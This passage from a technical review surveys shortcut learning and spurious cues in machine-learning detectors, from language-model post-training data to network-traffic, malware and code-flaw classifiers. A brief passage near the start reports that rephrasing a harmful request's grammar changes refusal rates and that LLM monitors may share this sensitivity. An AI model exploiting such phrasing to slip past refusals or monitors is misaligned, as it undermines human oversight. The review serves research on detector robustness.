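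The 13-billion-parameter version completed 94 percent of the facts correctly in the usual pattern, but only 40 percent in another subject's pattern. Unfamiliar phrasing can't explain most of this drop, because the model still scored 84 percent when the researchers paraphrased the sentence into a new structure. The results are what one would expect if the model had tied each pattern to a subject.

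Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the same grammatical pattern left accuracy at 93 percent. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign that grammar can override meaning. This result is weaker evidence than the drop in accuracy between patterns, because "France" is a reasonable guess for any garbled question about where Paris is. Random words in the right grammatical order reduced accuracy to 13 percent, so the pattern alone was not enough to keep accuracy high.

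The team also tested models it had not trained. When synonyms replaced the original words, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o at judging the mood of short messages fell from 69 percent on familiar patterns to 36 percent on unfamiliar ones. But the researchers couldn't see GPT-4o's training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly in that pattern's original wording. A model that did better with some wordings for any reason would show a gap on this test. Shaib and colleagues describe the GPT-4o results as speculative, and they did not test models that reason at length before answering.

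Changing the sentence pattern of a harmful request, but not its content, also made models more or less likely to refuse it, depending on the pattern. A language model that screens prompts or alerts could be similarly sensitive to phrasing.

### Cues that nobody planted

Developers turn a language model into an assistant through post-training, which teaches it behaviours such as following instructions, refusing some requests and writing code. They usually build the training data from separate blocks, each meant to teach one behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether accidental features of a block could trigger that behaviour where it doesn't belong.

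Most of the work concerned Tülu 3, an assistant developed by the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the training data. One tool searched for prompts that made the model misbehave. Another described the faulty response, found the 1,000 training responses with the most similar descriptions, and counted how many of their prompts shared each feature. Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with computer code they didn't call for, and 831 of the 1,000 matches came from prompts with formal, elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses are in a single block of coding exercises.

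In another block, which taught mathematics, about 23 percent of the prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 percent in the other mathematics data. In this block, 65 percent of the answers called on software that Tülu 3 cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model's use of this software rose by 50 percent. Its accuracy fell because it often invented wrong outputs for the software.

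The researchers also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a block of training data that had taught Tülu 3 to extract data. The model's answers became 70 percent shorter and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. Qwen2-7B was trained on different data, and its results on the same questions changed only slightly, so the new style had not simply made them harder.

Changing the training data gives the best evidence of what causes an error. About 250 examples taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventions, such as one that credited James Watt with the aeroplane. The model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. This error decreased in new training runs that either removed the rejections or added true claims for the model to accept. The retrained models still rejected more than 90 percent of the false claims.

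Murray and colleagues found similar behaviour in commercial assistants from late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no in all 20 trials of "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never answered no when "correct" was replaced with "true". The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't trace the cause. The tool searched specifically for failures, so the results don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use. The instructions that Anthropic normally gives its Claude models greatly reduced the failure rate but didn't eliminate the failures. Monitoring models usually have long instructions too, so testing them with bare prompts may overstate how often they make errors.

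### One spike in a sensor reading

In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) studied a model closer to a factory monitor than these language models, which mostly produce text. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer network, to sort time series (sequences of measurements) into two classes. They then added a spike to the first measurement of every training sequence in one class, left the test data unchanged and trained the network again.

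On a dataset of hand movements, test accuracy fell from 90 to 49 percent. None of the test sequences had a spike, so a network that had learned to look for one would put them all in the other class and have roughly this accuracy. The team repeated the procedure on 40 public datasets and found a clear effect in at least 24, including heart traces, electrical devices and a walking robot's accelerometer. In the rest the effect was not clear, even though the spike identified the class perfectly.

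A real recording could contain such a spike if, for example, technicians attached a sensor by hand only after a machine had started to fail. A model that relied on the spike would miss faults in any recording without it.

The study used only one architecture, and 14 of the 24 affected datasets had fewer than 100 training sequences. It shows that a single measurement can mislead an overparameterised network, but not that a large model pre-trained on sensor data would make the same mistake.

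### Whether larger models do better

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) directly compared Llama models of three sizes in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They planted cues in 10 or 90 percent of the training examples and trained 162 models across nine datasets and three training methods. The harm varied widely. Accuracy fell sharply when most of the approved answers to questions about a document were "no answer", but it hardly changed or rose slightly when correct solutions to mathematics problems always contained a common word such as "the".

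The two cues probably had different effects because a model can write "the" and still get the sum right, whereas "no answer" replaces the answer. A detector usually outputs only a label, so any reliance on a cue directly affects its verdict.

| Study | Sizes compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Lu | 17 to 4,097 neurons | Larger networks memorised noise faster but did better on new sums once they could fit every example |
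| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | 124 million to 7 billion parameters | No consistent order |
| Shaib and colleagues | 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters | Another subject's pattern cost 51, 41 and 54 points respectively |
| Murray and colleagues | 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters | All sizes learned the cues, the smallest most consistently |
| Shuieh and colleagues | 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters | Larger models possibly more robust, but inconclusive |

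The comparison by Murray and colleagues is especially useful because the three versions of Tülu 3 learned from the same fine-tuning data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* changed the model family along with the size, so it can't separate their effects. At 40 percent noise, the middle-sized Qwen2 lost the most points on both reviews and questions, and GPT-2 scored so low on the questions to begin with that its score had little room to fall. This doesn't match the paper's conclusion that noise hurt smaller models more on reviews and larger ones more on questions.

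Some of the disagreement may come from treating noise and cues as one problem. Extra capacity lets a network store random wrong labels separately from the rule it learns, leaving the rule intact, but there is no obvious reason why it would stop the network from relying on a cue. If so, a larger detector could cope better with a clerk's random mistakes and still rely on the laboratory machine's address. The results for Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 fit this explanation, although no experiment here varied noise, cues and size together.

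Larger models do not always handle noise better. Liu and Lu's networks did worst at about the size where they were just large enough to fit every example, and improved only beyond it, a pattern known as double descent. With a stronger penalty on large weights, the worst performance came at a larger size. A company that replaced a small detector with a medium-sized one could therefore make its errors worse.

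A model can also use more computation by reasoning for longer before it answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), researchers asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As some models reasoned for longer, they relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and their predictions got worse. One model, DeepSeek R1, improved with longer reasoning, though its errors remained larger than the other models'.

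### How planted cues differ from those in real records

Planted cues tend to be strong and easy to find. The spike marked every training example of its class, and each relation in the grammar experiment had a single pattern. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a Llama model to score reviews and added explicit tags to the text because the tags made the false correlation easier to learn. It also ran a version without tags, in which the cue was related to food and less obvious.

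Real records may contain many weak cues rather than one strong one, and experiments that plant a single strong cue reveal little about how models handle such a mixture. Suppose a network's traffic has 100 irrelevant features, each of which agrees with the label 55 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote among them would be right about 84 percent of the time. Removing any one feature would barely change the result, so an experimenter who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Cues in real traffic overlap, which makes the combined vote less accurate, but they are still hard to find.

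The patterns discovered in Tülu 3 are more realistic because nobody designed them, and they suggest that a model can learn a cue that is rare in its training data. The false denials came from about 250 examples in a dataset of 940,000, or less than 0.03 percent. Another 220 examples taught the model which institute had made it, and it sometimes credited that institute with other companies' models. Both sets of examples were small but consistent, and a company's records could contain a similar set if one short test campaign supplied every example of a rare attack.

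Planted wrong labels may also be too easy a test, because experimenters usually choose them at random. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites 2022 work by Zhu and colleagues on BERT, an earlier language model. BERT performed well with artificial wrong labels but much worse with realistic ones, where the chance of an error depended on the text. The refused connections labelled as botnet traffic in CICIDS2017 are also errors that depend on the input, so the small losses at 20 percent random noise are a poor guide to their effect.

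## Re-tests of network traffic detectors

In a re-test, researchers take a published dataset or detector, identify a cue the detector may have learned, disable it and measure performance again. If they suspect that the detector relies on the laboratory machine's address, they can scramble the addresses in the test data and see whether the trained model gets worse. They can also remove the addresses from the training data and train a new model, or keep the addresses and change the split so that no machine appears in both the training and test sets.

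These checks can give different results. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the addresses with zeros in the test data of two large pre-trained traffic models, YaTC and NetMamba, and the models' scores fell by 11 to 13 points. Almost all of the loss disappeared when the models were also trained on zeroed addresses, so some of the original drop may have come from the unfamiliar zeros. On this test, the retrained models could use other features in place of the addresses, though those features may also be spurious cues. On a dataset of website traffic, however, another pre-trained model, ET-BERT, scored 47.1 points lower without the addresses even after retraining.

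These scores are macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision and recall for one class:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

A re-test is easiest to interpret when only one thing changes. *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (2026) compares a random split of CICIDS2017 with splits by time and by conversation. For the two stricter splits, it also changes how short sequences of flows are padded, because the usual method, repeating the last flow, creates a pattern that a model can exploit. The study therefore tests the padding method separately, with the split held fixed.

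In 2022, Jacobs and colleagues introduced Trustee, a tool that helps researchers find possible spurious correlations by training a decision tree to imitate a finished detector. Researchers can read the tree and investigate any branch that depends on an address or a timestamp. The tree only approximates the detector, so they still need to test a suspicious branch with one of the checks above.

### A packet count against a neural network

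Another way to re-test a detector is to compare it with a very simple rule. If the rule matches a sophisticated detector, the data were probably too easy. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) tried this on Kitsune in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, a wider survey of security research. Kitsune is an intrusion detector that learns normal traffic patterns and flags departures from them. It computes 115 features for each packet and passes them through 12 small neural networks, whose outputs feed a final network. The test recording simulated the spread of Mirai, a type of botnet malware, on a Wi-Fi network of three PCs and nine smart devices.

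The team compared Kitsune with a rule that used only the number of packets in a sliding 10-second window. They calculated the quartiles Q1 and Q3 from attack-free traffic, the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the counts fall. The rule flagged any packet whose window had a count below Q1 − 1.5(Q3 − Q1) or above Q3 + 1.5(Q3 − Q1). At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the rule caught 99.6 percent of the malicious packets, while Kitsune caught 88.2 percent. With no false positives allowed, the rule still caught 99.6 percent and Kitsune caught 87.3 percent.

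The rule did well because the packet rate changed sharply when the attack began, after 74 minutes. All the harmless activity also seemed to stop at that moment, which led Arp and colleagues to suspect that someone had merged separate recordings. A burst of packets may be a real sign of an infection, but a dozen ordinary devices suddenly ceasing to send traffic looks like an artefact of how the data was collected.

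Arp and colleagues caution that their packet-rate rule might not catch Mirai on a real network, where the infection would be a tiny part of the traffic, and that Kitsune may detect other attacks well. Their comparison shows that a detector could score highly on this recording without learning anything more specific about Mirai than the packet rate, but it doesn't establish whether Kitsune relied on that rate.

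### One attacking machine and a calendar

In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) audited CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a dataset from a test network of internet-connected devices. Of its 3,617,388 flows, 849,395 are background traffic, and the rest come from 126 recording sessions covering seven types of attack.

The audit found two obvious cues before any model was trained. One machine sent 99.50 percent of the attack flows in six of the seven types. The exception was ARP spoofing, in which an attacker tricks other devices into routing their traffic through its machine, so many of the flows carry the victims' addresses. The testers had also recorded the background traffic first and then each type of attack in its own period, so a flow's timestamp alone showed which type of attack it could belong to.

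Roy and Minu trained a small neural network, a linear classifier and two models that combine decision trees (LightGBM and a random forest). They used a session-disjoint split for the 126 recordings and divided the background traffic at random. They repeated each experiment with three random divisions of the data. The table gives the average macro-F1 and its standard deviation, in percent.

| Model | All features except timestamps | Addresses removed | Behaviour only | Behaviour and timestamps |
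|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 88.36 ± 6.42 | 88.07 ± 6.50 | 92.58 ± 8.18 | 99.28 ± 0.42 |
| Random forest | 89.11 ± 6.49 | 89.09 ± 6.48 | 92.59 ± 8.18 | 97.37 ± 1.17 |
| Neural network | 88.66 ± 6.42 | 88.65 ± 6.43 | 92.55 ± 8.18 | 84.07 ± 13.03 |
| Linear classifier | 89.86 ± 6.42 | 89.33 ± 6.45 | 90.62 ± 7.00 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |

"Behaviour" means 55 measurements such as packet sizes, durations and pauses. The full set adds network addresses, hardware addresses, port numbers and details of the applications and protocols.

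Deleting only the addresses barely changed the scores, but the original models may still have relied on them. The same machine launched the attacks in training and in testing, so relying on its address would not have lowered a model's score, and a model retrained without addresses could use other fields instead. Yu and colleagues found a similar redundancy in another dataset. A classifier given only the destination port scored 48 points lower when all the packets of a flow had to stay in the same set, so the port was clearly a cue. Yet removing the port from a classifier given every field changed its score by only 0.1 points.

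The session-disjoint split did not remove the timestamp shortcut either. Each attack type's sessions all fell in the same period, so the test sessions came from the same days as the training sessions. A decision tree can cut time into windows and apply a different rule in each. A linear classifier gives each timestamp feature a single weight, so it can favour earlier or later flows but can't pick out scattered windows. Its score stayed the same. On a live network, every flow would be later than the recording, so a tree would place it in the last window, which in this dataset belongs to one particular attack.

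The neural network became less reliable when given timestamps. Its recall on denial-of-service attacks averaged 72.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 47.6 points. Two runs that caught nearly every attack and a third that caught about 18 percent would produce those figures.

### How secure the audit's differences are

LightGBM scored about four points higher with behavioural features alone, but this gain is based on three runs and is smaller than the deviations of six to eight points. With those features, three different models all had a deviation of 8.18 points, which suggests that most of the variation came from which sessions were in the test set. Comparing the feature sets within each train-test split would therefore be more informative, but the paper reports only averages and deviations.

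The results for individual attacks give firmer evidence about timestamps. LightGBM caught 35.66 percent of the spoofing flows from behaviour alone and 99.50 percent with timestamps, and neither figure varied by more than half a percentage point between runs. Spoofed traffic looks much like ordinary traffic, so most of that improvement must have come from the dates in the timestamps.

DNS beaconing, in which an infected machine periodically contacts its controller through requests disguised as ordinary address lookups, gave the opposite result. All the models except the linear one caught 27.78 percent of these flows with the full feature set and none with only the behavioural features. Roy and Minu conclude that the models had memorised the attacker's address. But the behavioural set also lacks the ports and protocol details, and they don't report the beaconing result with only the addresses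 removed. The 27.78 percent figure is also unreliable. Its deviation of 4.81 points would fit runs of 25, 25 and 33.3 percent, and such simple fractions suggest that the result depended on a few flows or sessions.

A single beaconing flow may have no core feature. Each flow resembles a normal lookup, and its repetition at intervals is what distinguishes it. A detector that processes flows one at a time can't detect this repetition, so it may only be able to score above zero by using a shortcut.

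Roy and Minu also shuffled all the flows and tested LightGBM in the conventional way. Its recall over all attacks rose by 14.0 points with the addresses removed, 12.9 points with the full set and 5.2 points with behaviour only. They attribute the increase to flows from the same session appearing in both training and test sets. But macro-F1 did not improve for any feature set, because precision also changed. With behaviour only, precision fell from 86.8 to 73.4 percent, and macro-F1 fell by 3.9 points.

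The rise in recall may partly reflect a different mix of attacks. Spoofing, which LightGBM mostly misses, makes up 8 percent of attack flows in the whole dataset, but a split by session can put a larger share of it into the test set. Weighting LightGBM's behaviour-only recall on each attack in the session-disjoint tests by that attack's share of the whole dataset gives 94.4 percent, almost the same as the 94.45 percent in the shuffled test. LightGBM therefore seems to have gained nothing from training on other flows from the same session when it used only behaviour features. The paper doesn't give the figures needed to repeat this calculation for the feature sets with larger gains.

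### What a traffic model can read through encryption

None of the models in the audit is large. Developers usually pre-train the large models in this field by hiding some of the traffic's bytes and having the model predict them from the rest. ET-BERT, which has about 160 million parameters, treats bytes somewhat like words. YaTC arranges a flow's packets like the rows of an image. netFound reads header fields, such as packet length, and the first 12 bytes of each packet's contents.

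In most re-tests, the models' task is to identify the website or application behind an encrypted connection, although one common dataset, USTC-TFC, also contains malware traffic. The results are therefore better evidence of what the models learn from traffic than of how many attacks they would catch.

TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, encrypts the contents of a connection. An observer can still see the addresses, ports, packet sizes and timing, along with parts of the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two machines agree on how to encrypt. In *SoK*, a systematisation of research on encrypted traffic classifiers, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out that under TLS 1.3 a model should be able to learn nothing from the encrypted data itself except its length. Many earlier studies had assumed that encryption leaves detectable patterns.

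Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that most of the proposed classifiers had used unencrypted traffic, because their datasets dated from before 2018. *FlowCLIP* (Choi, 2026) cites an unencrypted share of 98.9 percent for ISCXVPN2016, one of the most popular of these datasets. A model can do well on such data by reading text that modern encryption would hide. In 348 experiments that hid features from leading classifiers, Wickramasinghe and colleagues also found overfitting to details of individual sessions, such as fields that start from a random value in each connection.

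In *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) looked for the usable information in the traffic and found that one byte helped to predict the next in the readable parts but gave almost no help in the encrypted parts. They then shuffled bytes in CSTNET, a set of TLS 1.3 website traffic, and tested their own model on the first five packets of each flow. Shuffling the contents of the last four packets lowered accuracy only from 90.35 to 89.04 percent. Shuffling the first packet, which can contain the server's part of the handshake, lowered it to 61.14 percent.

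*When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) found that packet bytes were most informative for weakly encrypted malware produced by similar code, whereas the sequence of packets was most informative for strongly encrypted website traffic. A result about bytes in website traffic therefore may not apply to a malware detector.

### Packets from one flow on both sides

The most common evaluation fault is shuffling individual packets before splitting them into training and test sets. TCP, the protocol that carries most web connections, numbers the bytes it sends from a random starting point, so packets from one flow have nearby numbers that few other flows share. If some of a flow's packets are in the training set, a model can label the rest by matching their numbers to those it memorised.

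*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) re-tested six pre-trained models, including ET-BERT, YaTC and netFound. Earlier papers had reported accuracies of up to 98 percent for such models on encrypted traffic. In the re-test, the models had to identify which of 120 websites a single packet came from, and no flow had packets in both the training and test sets. The previously published models barely reached 40 percent. That is still far better than guessing, so they had learned something that carried over to new flows.

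Zhao and colleagues then froze the models, keeping the pre-trained weights fixed and training only a final classifier. Accuracy fell below 30 percent. They conclude that pre-training had contributed little and that fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples had essentially retrained the models from scratch. Their own model, Pcap-Encoder, reads only packet headers and kept its performance when frozen, but a much simpler classifier did as well or better.

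Of the eight earlier models the paper lists, four used the flawed split by packet, three (including netFound) kept flows together, and YaTC's method was unclear. Some models had another advantage because their developers used the same datasets for pre-training and the final task. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) argues more broadly that methods borrowed from language and image processing may be unsuitable for classifying traffic.

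### Machines on both sides

Even when all packets from a flow go into either the training set or the test set, the same machine can appear in both. Liu and colleagues split CSTNET this way and found that including addresses and ports raised ET-BERT's macro-F1 from 60.04 to 85.23 percent and YaTC's from 74.42 to 92.92 percent. Many combinations of addresses and ports occurred with only one application, so the models could use them to identify the application.

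Yu and colleagues used a stricter split that kept every flow started by a given machine in the same set. Macro-F1 fell sharply for both the pre-trained models and a simple linear classifier.

| Model | ISCXVPN, random flows | ISCXVPN, new machines | USTC-TFC, random flows | USTC-TFC, new machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC | 78.3 | 23.2 | 99.1 | 75.2 |
| NetMamba | 72.6 | 23.6 | 98.7 | 75.4 |
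| Linear classifier | 50.2 | 18.9 | 97.8 | 74.1 |

On USTC-TFC, the dataset with malware, the large models beat the linear one by only about a point in both tests. Their 99 percent score on random flows was therefore weak evidence of what pre-training added.

Shortcuts may not account for the whole drop, because machines differ in how they use the same application, and setting some of them aside can leave a class with few training examples. A more controlled experiment varied the share of source addresses that appeared in both the training and test sets. Increasing it from none to all raised ET-BERT's accuracy by 32 points when all the fields were visible, but by only about 8 points after the team hid the addresses, ports and other identifiers. Most of the gain therefore depended on those identifiers. The remaining 8 points suggest that a model can also recognise a machine in other ways,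 so masking the addresses doesn't fully solve the problem of having the same machines in both sets.

### A change in the handshake

A cue can also stop working because the protocol changes. Websites are adopting a hybrid key exchange that adds protection against future quantum computers. It increases the client's contribution from 32 to 1,216 bytes, which alters packet sizes and shifts the positions of later bytes. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Colossus with Feet of Clay*, found the new exchange in use at about half of the 2,060 popular websites they checked.

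Li and colleagues visited 195 websites with the new exchange switched on and off in the same browser, keeping other collection conditions fixed. ET-BERT identified 93.2 percent of the visits when trained and tested on the old exchange, but only 62.6 percent when tested on the new one. YaTC fell from 100 to 35.8 percent. When trained on the new traffic instead, ET-BERT identified 93.3 percent and YaTC 99.9 percent. The websites were still recognisable in the new traffic, but the models trained on the old traffic had relied on features that the new handshake changed.

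YaTC's results need some caution. Its accuracy was 72.5 percent when 80 percent of the test traffic used the new exchange, but a fixed model should score close to the weighted average of its results on the two kinds of traffic, which is about 49 percent for that mixture. The paper reports the uneven pattern but doesn't explain it. ET-BERT's accuracy, by contrast, declined steadily as the share of new traffic grew.

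### The case for pre-training

Defenders of pre-training accept much of this evidence but blame the way earlier models were built. Liu and colleagues argue that ET-BERT's pre-training task contains a shortcut of its own. ET-BERT reads overlapping pairs of bytes, so a sequence a, b, c, d becomes (a, b), (b, c) and (c, d). If the middle pair is hidden, the model can copy both of its bytes from the neighbouring pairs, so it learns little about how traffic is structured. YaTC hides neighbouring bytes together, which removes the most useful context, and its predictions drift towards average values.

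Liu and colleagues built models that predict single bytes, then trained a combined model, AlignTraffic, to match two different representations of the same traffic. They kept flows separate and masked the addresses and ports. AlignTraffic reached a macro-F1 of 89.20 percent on CSTNET, compared with 58.50 percent for the best simple method, and led by 6 to 24 points on three other public tasks. When frozen, it scored 64.22 percent on CSTNET, compared with 11.49 percent for ET-BERT. These results counter the claim that pre-training on encrypted traffic can't produce anything useful.

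The advantage depended on the model's input. On single packets from CSTNET, AlignTraffic scored 24.97 percent and the simple method 63.73 percent. This fits the shuffling experiment, because most individual packets lack the readable part of the handshake. No method did well on traffic from Tor, a network that hides connections inside further layers of encryption. AlignTraffic scored highest there, at 25.78 percent.

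The public comparisons separated flows, but not machines, between training and test data, so the scores may include some of the benefit that Yu and colleagues measured even with identifiers hidden. Liu and colleagues also tested AlignTraffic in two cities whose traffic was not in its training data, and it beat an existing industrial system by 0.66 points in Beijing and 4.74 points in Xi'an. These gains are much smaller than the one on CSTNET, though they were measured against a different and probably stronger system. On a private set of traffic from 165 applications, AlignTraffic's accuracy was 94.54 percent but its macro-F1 was only 51.26 percent, so it must have recognised many of the rarer applications poorly.

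Choi's model, FlowCLIP, avoids the suspect fields by using only the size, timing and direction of up to 30 packets per flow. It learns to match each flow with the domain name it was contacting. Choi trained it on one week of traffic from an internet provider's network and tested it on the next three weeks. Each week had 34 to 44 million flows. With its pre-trained weights frozen, FlowCLIP every week outperformed a nearest-neighbour method and XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method.

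This test prevents a model from using addresses or the raw bytes of packets, and the time gap makes it closer to real use than a shuffled split. But Choi ran each model with a single random seed and left XGBoost mostly on its default settings. The domain names used in pre-training also supplied the labels for the final task. The result therefore supports pre-training on flows that already carry names more than it supports pre-training on unlabelled traffic, as ET-BERT and YaTC do.

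## Re-tests of malware and code-flaw detectors, and surveys of the research

Detectors that read programs instead of network traffic can also learn where their examples came from. Researchers seldom find harmful and harmless programs in the same place, so they combine separate collections, and any difference between the collections then predicts the label. Arp and colleagues, whose packet-counting rule outperformed Kitsune, ran similar checks on detectors of malicious phone apps and flawed source code. They first published the work in 2022 as *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*.

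### Android apps from different markets

AndroZoo is a research collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. About 80 percent of its harmless apps come from the Google Play store, whereas most of its malicious apps come from Chinese markets. A detector trained on a random sample of these apps could do well just by recognising which market each app came from.

Arp and colleagues measured the effect with two datasets built around the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. One also contained 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets, and the other contained 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. They trained and tested linear classifiers on each dataset, using the features of two published detectors, Drebin and Opseqs. Drebin's features include the web addresses an app contains, while Opseqs uses sequences of low-level instructions. The table gives the results in percent.

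| Measure | Drebin, Chinese-market malware | Drebin, Google Play malware | Opseqs, Chinese-market malware | Opseqs, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.4 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 73.4 |
| Precision | 96.8 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 71.3 |
| Accuracy | 99.4 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 94.8 |

With Drebin's features, the share of malware the classifier missed rose from 3.6 to 15.4 percent. Accuracy hardly changed, because ten in eleven apps were harmless. The web address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the classifier had probably learned to recognise Google Play as well as malware.

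That address can't explain the whole difference, because Opseqs doesn't read web addresses and its recall fell even more. The instructions may carry other traces of the market. Malware that reaches Google Play may also be better disguised, so some of the drop may come from a harder task rather than a lost cue.

The experiment may understate the problem in another respect. Each classifier was trained on the same mixture of apps that it was tested on, so the one tested on Google Play malware had already been trained on examples of it. A detector trained only on Chinese-market malware could do much worse at screening apps from Google Play, because it would have learned to treat that store's address as a sign of safety.

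### Empty space in Windows programs

Some malware detectors read a Windows program's raw bytes rather than hand-picked features. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) measured how much two such networks, MalConv and BBDNN, depend on bytes that do nothing, in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*. A compiler, which turns source code into a program, must align the sections of the file it produces, so it allocates some of them extra space, which holds no code.

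The measurement used integrated gradients, a method that starts from an empty input and changes it in small steps into the real file. At each step it records how sensitive the network's output is to each byte, then averages the results. Perasso and colleagues squared these values, summed them for each region of the file and divided by the total. They did this for 210 malicious and 210 harmless programs.

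| Network | Files | Share on empty space | Share on program code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Harmless | 26% | 54% |
| MalConv | Malicious | 9% | 51% |
| BBDNN | Harmless | 41% | 48% |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 11% | 55% |

For BBDNN, the empty space in harmless files mattered almost as much as the code. But squaring gives extra weight to a few large values and discards their sign, so 41 percent is not the share of verdicts that the empty space decided. Measuring that share would require changing the empty bytes and checking how often the verdict changed.

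The difference between harmless and malicious files may also be due to the choice of files. All the harmless programs came from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation, and files from one publisher may share layout features that other harmless software lacks. The share also depends on how much of a file fits in the network's input, which was limited to 1 megabyte for MalConv and 100 kilobytes for BBDNN. Perasso and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. Both networks are fairly simple, and the study doesn't cover large pre-trained models.

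### Brackets, commas and unused templates

VulDeePecker is a neural network that checks short pieces of C and C++ code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Arp and colleagues trained it on 39,757 snippets, 26 percent of which were labelled as having a flaw in how they handle buffers, the areas of memory where programs store data. They then traced its predictions back to individual tokens (the words, numbers and symbols in the code). Brackets and commas were among the most important tokens, although they are common in both flawed and sound code.

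A linear classifier that counted sequences of three tokens caught 96.3 percent of the flawed snippets at a false-positive rate of 2.9 percent. VulDeePecker, which had 18 times as many parameters, caught 81.8 percent at the same rate, so it seems to have gained little from reading a whole snippet in order. But the linear classifier's advantage depends on the alarm threshold. The two models were almost equal, at 98.4 and 98.6 percent, on a measure that covers all thresholds, the chance that a flawed snippet ranks above a sound one.

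VulDeePecker replaces numbers with generic tokens and cuts each snippet off after 50 tokens, which makes some flaws impossible to detect. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data than the buffer can hold, and nobody could tell whether the data fit without knowing the sizes. If a snippet's label depends on those sizes, a model can get the label right only by guessing, by memorising it or by using some other feature that correlates with it.

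Arp and colleagues found a stronger dependence in software that identifies who wrote a program. Their experiment combined removing a cue with retraining, though identifying authors is not a monitoring task. They used 1,632 files by 204 entrants to Google Code Jam, a programming contest. Entrants in a hurry paste in their own templates and leave much of the code unused, and this unused code was the cue. Removing it from the test files lowered the accuracy of two leading methods by 48 percent. After retraining on files without unused code, accuracy was only 6 and 7 percent below the original level.

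The original models had relied heavily on the templates, even though the rest of the code was almost enough to identify the author. Unfamiliar input is less likely to be the explanation here than for the traffic models tested with zeroed addresses, because a program without its unused code is still an ordinary program.

### Scoring well from word counts

In most research on flaw detection, a model judges one function (a named block of code that other parts of the program can call) at a time. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed 81 papers from leading venues and found that 88 percent framed the task this way. They then trained a standard classifier only on how many times each word appeared in a function. Word counts leave out the order of the code, and so its structure, including which instructions run under which conditions.

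Two security researchers also checked the labels by hand, examining 100 functions labelled as vulnerable in each of three popular datasets. This took more than 150 hours in total. The scores in the table are F1 scores in percent, and the last column is calculated from the label check.

| Dataset | Labelled flaws that were real | Best published detector | Word counts only | Highest score for a perfect detector |
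|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 39% | 96 | 86 | about 56 |
| Devign | 47% | 68 | 62 | about 64 |
| DiverseVul | 65% | 48 | 11 | about 79 |

A perfect detector would flag only the real flaws. On BigVul its recall would be 39 percent, because the dataset would count every function wrongly labelled vulnerable as a miss. Even with 100 percent precision, its F1 score would be 2 × 1 × 0.39 / 1.39, or about 0.56. The published detector and the word counts both scored far above this, which was possible only if they reproduced many of the wrong labels. The estimate assumes that the test labels are as unreliable as those in the sample, and a looser definition of a vulnerable function would raise the limit.

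These wrong labels are easier to learn than random mistakes because they follow a pattern. The datasets label the old version of every function changed by a security patch as vulnerable. A programmer who fixes one function by giving it an extra argument must also edit the functions that call it, so those functions are labelled vulnerable too. These edits caused 48 percent of the wrong labels in the BigVul sample. The rest came from unrelated tidying and from patches that fixed no vulnerability. A model that learns which functions tend to change in security patches will match the labels without finding the flaw.

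Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that published detectors rely on the same features as the word-count classifier. They removed the code's structure only for a simple classifier, and did not test whether a trained language model would score as well without that structure in its input. On DiverseVul, the word-count classifier scored far below the best detector, so that dataset may contain fewer cues that word counts can pick up.

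They also argue that the task is impossible as usually set. All 151 real flaws in their sample depended on something outside the function. For example, one function crashes if a particular argument is zero, but whether that can happen depends on the code that calls it. For 82 of 90 supposedly secure functions, they could invent a context that would make the function vulnerable. They conclude that only spurious correlations can plausibly explain high scores.

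That conclusion is too strong for modest scores. A function that divides by an unchecked argument is more likely to be vulnerable than one that checks it first, even if the surrounding code is needed to tell for certain. The missing check is a core feature, since adding it would remove the flaw. Such features could raise a detector's score above chance, but they can't explain a score above the limit for perfect detection.

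### A flawed function and its patched version

A flawed function and its patched version are almost identical, so most cues are present in both. Risse and Böhme (2023) used such pairs to test six pre-trained code models in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*. They fine-tuned the models on Devign in the usual way, then tested them on flawed functions from the same dataset and their patched versions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

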